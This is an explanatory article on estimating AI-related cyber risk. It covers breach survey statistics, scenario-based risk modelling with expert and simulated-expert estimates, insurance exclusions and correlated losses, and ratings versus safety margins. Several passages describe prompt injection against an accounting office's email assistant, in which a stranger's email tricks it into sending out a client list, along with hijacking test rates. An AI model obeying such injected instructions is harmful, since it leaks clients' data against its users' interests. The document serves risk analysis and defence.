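Surveys can capture incidents that never appear in the news. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports the latest results of the best-known survey of breach costs, which the Ponemon Institute carried out and IBM sponsored. The survey covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million, and more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. A year earlier, the figures were $4.44 million and 13%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

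Every organisation in the 2026 sample had already had a breach of some kind, so the fifth that suffered an attack on their AI is a fifth of breached organisations, not of all organisations. The survey doesn't include the percentage of comparable organisations that have a breach in a given year. If it is 5%, then 1% of all comparable organisations suffered an attack on their AI, and if it is 30%, then 6% did.

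The rise from 13% to more than 20% is also hard to interpret. Attackers may have become more active, but organisations may also have used more AI or become better at noticing attacks. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that another 8% of organisations in the 2025 survey didn't know whether their AI had been compromised, so the true share that year could have been as high as 21%, even if every "no" was correct.

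The accounting office can't use the average cost as its own loss per successful attack. Ten breaches that cost $4.99 million each have the same average as nine that cost $500,000 and one that costs $45.4 million. The average also covers breaches of every kind. Two figures for AI are also easy to confuse. IBM reports an average of $6 million for breaches in which attackers used AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for model inversion, an attack on AI itself in which the attacker reconstructs private training data from a model.

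The causes are probably more useful to a developer than the costs. The two most common causes of breaches involving AI, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins. A company that only tested its model for jailbreaks would have missed both problems.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

When incident records are too sparse to give a rate, analysts can divide an attack into stages and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The paper estimates how much more harm criminals and spies could do with AI's help, not how much harm attacks on AI systems would cause, but the same calculation could be applied to the accounting office.

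They began by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. One was a ransomware attack on a small business by attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of skill. Each scenario has four factors:

**expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into stages using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking tactics. An attacker might have to get into the network, move to the right computer and encrypt its files. If these stages have success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, the whole attack succeeds 6% of the time. If an attacker can try two independent ways of getting in, with success rates of 20% and 30%, at least one works 44% of the time.

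The probability of passing each stage of an attack has to be calculated for attackers who have passed the previous stage. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass both stages of an attack, and the rest are beginners who pass neither. Each stage then has a 50% success rate across all attackers, and 50% of attacks succeed, because every attacker who passes the first stage is an expert who also passes the second. Multiplying the two 50% rates would wrongly give 25%.

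The researchers next set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents, police and industry reports, and case studies. An expert reviewed each model. The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could complete certain tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

No data links benchmark scores to real attacks, so this step relied on expert judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone had ten factors and five levels of ability, which could mean 50 sets of estimates per expert in each round. To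 reduce this work, the researchers left out factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%.

This was so much work that the human experts covered only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates by repeating a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The results of all the runs form a distribution.

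### What a simulation adds

Simply multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is

**(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

If the lowest plausible loss is $10,000, the most likely is $50,000 and the highest is $250,000, the mean is about $77,000. The possibility of a large loss raises the mean well above the most likely loss.

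A simulation can also narrow a range. The accounting office's earlier range was $10,000 to $40 million a year, with the top 4,000 times the bottom. Suppose the office is 90% confident in its range for each factor, the factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The expected yearly loss then has a 90% range of about $56,000 to $7.1 million, with the top roughly 125 times the bottom. The range is narrower because the three factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest, or all at their highest, at the same time.

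The median is about $630,000 and the mean about $1.9 million, so an office that reports a single number should say which one it is. The narrower range also depends on the factors being independent. If they rise together, the range can be almost as wide as before.

### How far to trust the results

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Their estimate fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. These decreases may partly be an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses from the average.

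The human experts didn't always use the information they had. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

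That comparison measures only whether the two groups agree, and both could be wrong. One expert also checked the simulated estimates for implausible values, but nobody compared the predictions with later losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also list omissions, including how defenders might respond, partly successful attacks and entirely new kinds of attack. Very large but rare losses are also hard to estimate intuitively.

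The strongest argument for the study is that it makes disagreements specific. Two people who rate a risk as "high" and "medium" may not know why they differ, but if one expects 50 attackers and the other 5,000, they know what to investigate.

### Adapting the method to attacks on AI

To estimate the risk to the accounting office's email assistant, an analyst could keep the four factors and the simulation but would have to replace most of the inputs.

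| Input | In the study of misuse | For an attack on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | It helps the attacker | It is the target, and may help the attacker too |
| Stages | Conventional hacking tactics | Delivering the email, getting the assistant to obey, using its permissions, avoiding notice |
| Baseline | Years of data on familiar crimes | Very few confirmed cases |
| Test evidence | Hacking benchmarks | Success rates against this version, with a stated number of attempts |
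| Victims | Broad classes of organisation | Offices whose assistants have similar permissions |
| How long it lasts | Until criminals' methods or tools change | Possibly only until the next model update |

The baseline is probably the hardest to replace. Ransomware gangs have attacked small businesses for years, so experts can start from existing records, even poor ones. For a new kind of attack, the baseline may include no attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a realistic number is then a different problem from estimating a change.

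However, the office could estimate the middle of the calculation better than the study did. The study had to guess what a benchmark score meant for a real attack, whereas the office can send doctored invoices to a copy of its own assistant. That test would still measure only one stage of the attack. If half of malicious emails reach the assistant, it obeys 2% of those, and an employee stops half of the resulting actions, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Using the 2% for the whole attack would overstate the risk by a factor of four.

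The analyst would also need to account for links between victims. The office cares about its own loss, but an insurer that covers 1,000 such offices needs to know how often they will all lose money in the same year.

### When many firms lose at once

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack on its AI. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total exceeds $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so holding $20 million would cover the losses in almost every year.

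Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that affects every firm at once. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the expected total is still $10 million. But in one year out of 100, the insurer owes $1 billion. No one could distinguish these two situations by testing a single firm's assistant.

Real portfolios are somewhere in between. The LiteLLM compromise in March exposed about 2,500 organisations through one shared library, but they didn't all suffer the same loss. Firms that share a model also differ in what they let it do.

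Buying from several vendors doesn't spread the risk if their products all rely on one underlying model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about the models that insurers use, but the same reasoning applies to insurers' customers.

The current size of this danger is unclear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk of many simultaneous AI losses as currently low, or manageable if insurers exclude some of it. The paper predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers and give AI more important work.

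### What insurers have done

Insurers have moved in two directions. Some have excluded AI from ordinary policies, while others have started to sell cover for it.

In January 2026, new standard forms took effect that let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One of the forms excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately, so a filing doesn't prove that customers have lost cover. By November, however, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability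 policies.

Many insurance policies don't mention AI, which Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call "silent-AI exposure" in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. A claim under such a policy may end in a dispute. For example, a cyber policy might cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and a stranger's email might trick an accounting office's AI assistant into sending out the client list. The assistant was authorized to open the list and the stranger only sent an email, so who pays can depend on how the policy defines the event.

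Some new products are meant to reduce this doubt. In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) launched a package that combines cyber insurance with a separate AI policy, which has a limit of $25 million or more per organisation. The AI policy covers wrong outputs and harmful actions by agents where no cyber event has occurred, and set rules divide mixed cases between the two policies. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell's policy is designed to cover agents that exceed their authority or expose data, which is similar to the accounting office's problem.

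The insurers' reasons mostly concern measurement. AIG told a regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase over time. Chaucer's head of cyber insurance said the danger was that AI would distort types of cover "it was never priced for". Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't easily price a mistake by one AI provider that causes losses at many companies at once.

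An insurer can sell a policy without having measured the risk accurately, because a limit caps what it can lose on each customer and exclusions remove the cases it finds hardest to price. Public descriptions of these products are weak evidence of what they will pay. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, but they stress that their results describe insurers' public claims and not the outcome of any particular case. Records of paid claims would eventually provide better data on costs, though only for losses that customers noticed and their policies covered.

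### Numbers, ratings or margins

Some researchers think probabilities are the wrong way to measure AI risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites an argument by Dobbe that failures of AI systems come from complex interactions between people and technology, not from random faults in components. The paper replies that this is true of all complex engineered systems, and that other industries estimate their risks anyway. The reply is fair, but those industries have collected data on their systems, and the paper doesn't supply equivalent data for AI.

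Ratings such as "low" and "high" require less data and are useful where money is a poor measure of harm, as with privacy or free expression. Gasiola and colleagues argue that people can often say which of two harms is worse without putting a price on either. Governments can also use ratings to compare very different threats. For example, the UK's National Risk Register places pandemics and cyberattacks on the same chart of likelihood and impact.

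But ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose an office calls a probability "high" from 10% and a loss "high" from $1 million. One risk has a 9% chance of a $10 million loss, and another has an 11% chance of a $1.1 million loss. Only the second is rated high on both scales, although the first has more than seven times the expected loss. Ratings also can't show whether a $20,000 filter is worth buying.

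A numerical range can sometimes settle a decision, even if it is very wide. The office's expected loss was between about $56,000 and $7.1 million a year. If a $20,000 filter would halve the loss, it would save at least $28,000, so the office should buy it. A $500,000 security programme with the same effect is worthwhile only if the expected loss is above $1 million. To decide on the programme, the office needs to know whether the loss is above that threshold, but not whether it is $3 million or $6 million.

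Readers may remember the median and forget the range. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, say a good metric should give the same value whoever does the measuring. An estimate that changes tenfold with the choice of experts doesn't meet that standard, so anyone who publishes one should include its range and assumptions.

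An expected loss can also hide a rare disaster. Gasiola and colleagues therefore describe a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first identifies the systems that could do the most serious harm and then estimates probabilities. They think the AI Act implies this approach. It suits security fairly well, because a hospital usually knows more about the value of its records than about how many people want to steal them. However, it could overlook small frauds that happen thousands of times.

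The third option is to leave a safety margin without calculating a probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same for AI but note that current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees. A developer can more easily guarantee the behaviour of ordinary code around the model, such as a payment limit.

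The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in a model's abilities and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. Choosing the size of the margin is also hard. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks written for the updated model succeeded about seven times as often as known ones, so a developer who had doubled the known rate would still have greatly underestimated the new attacks' success. A limit on payments avoids this problem, but no such limit can undo the leak of a patient's records.
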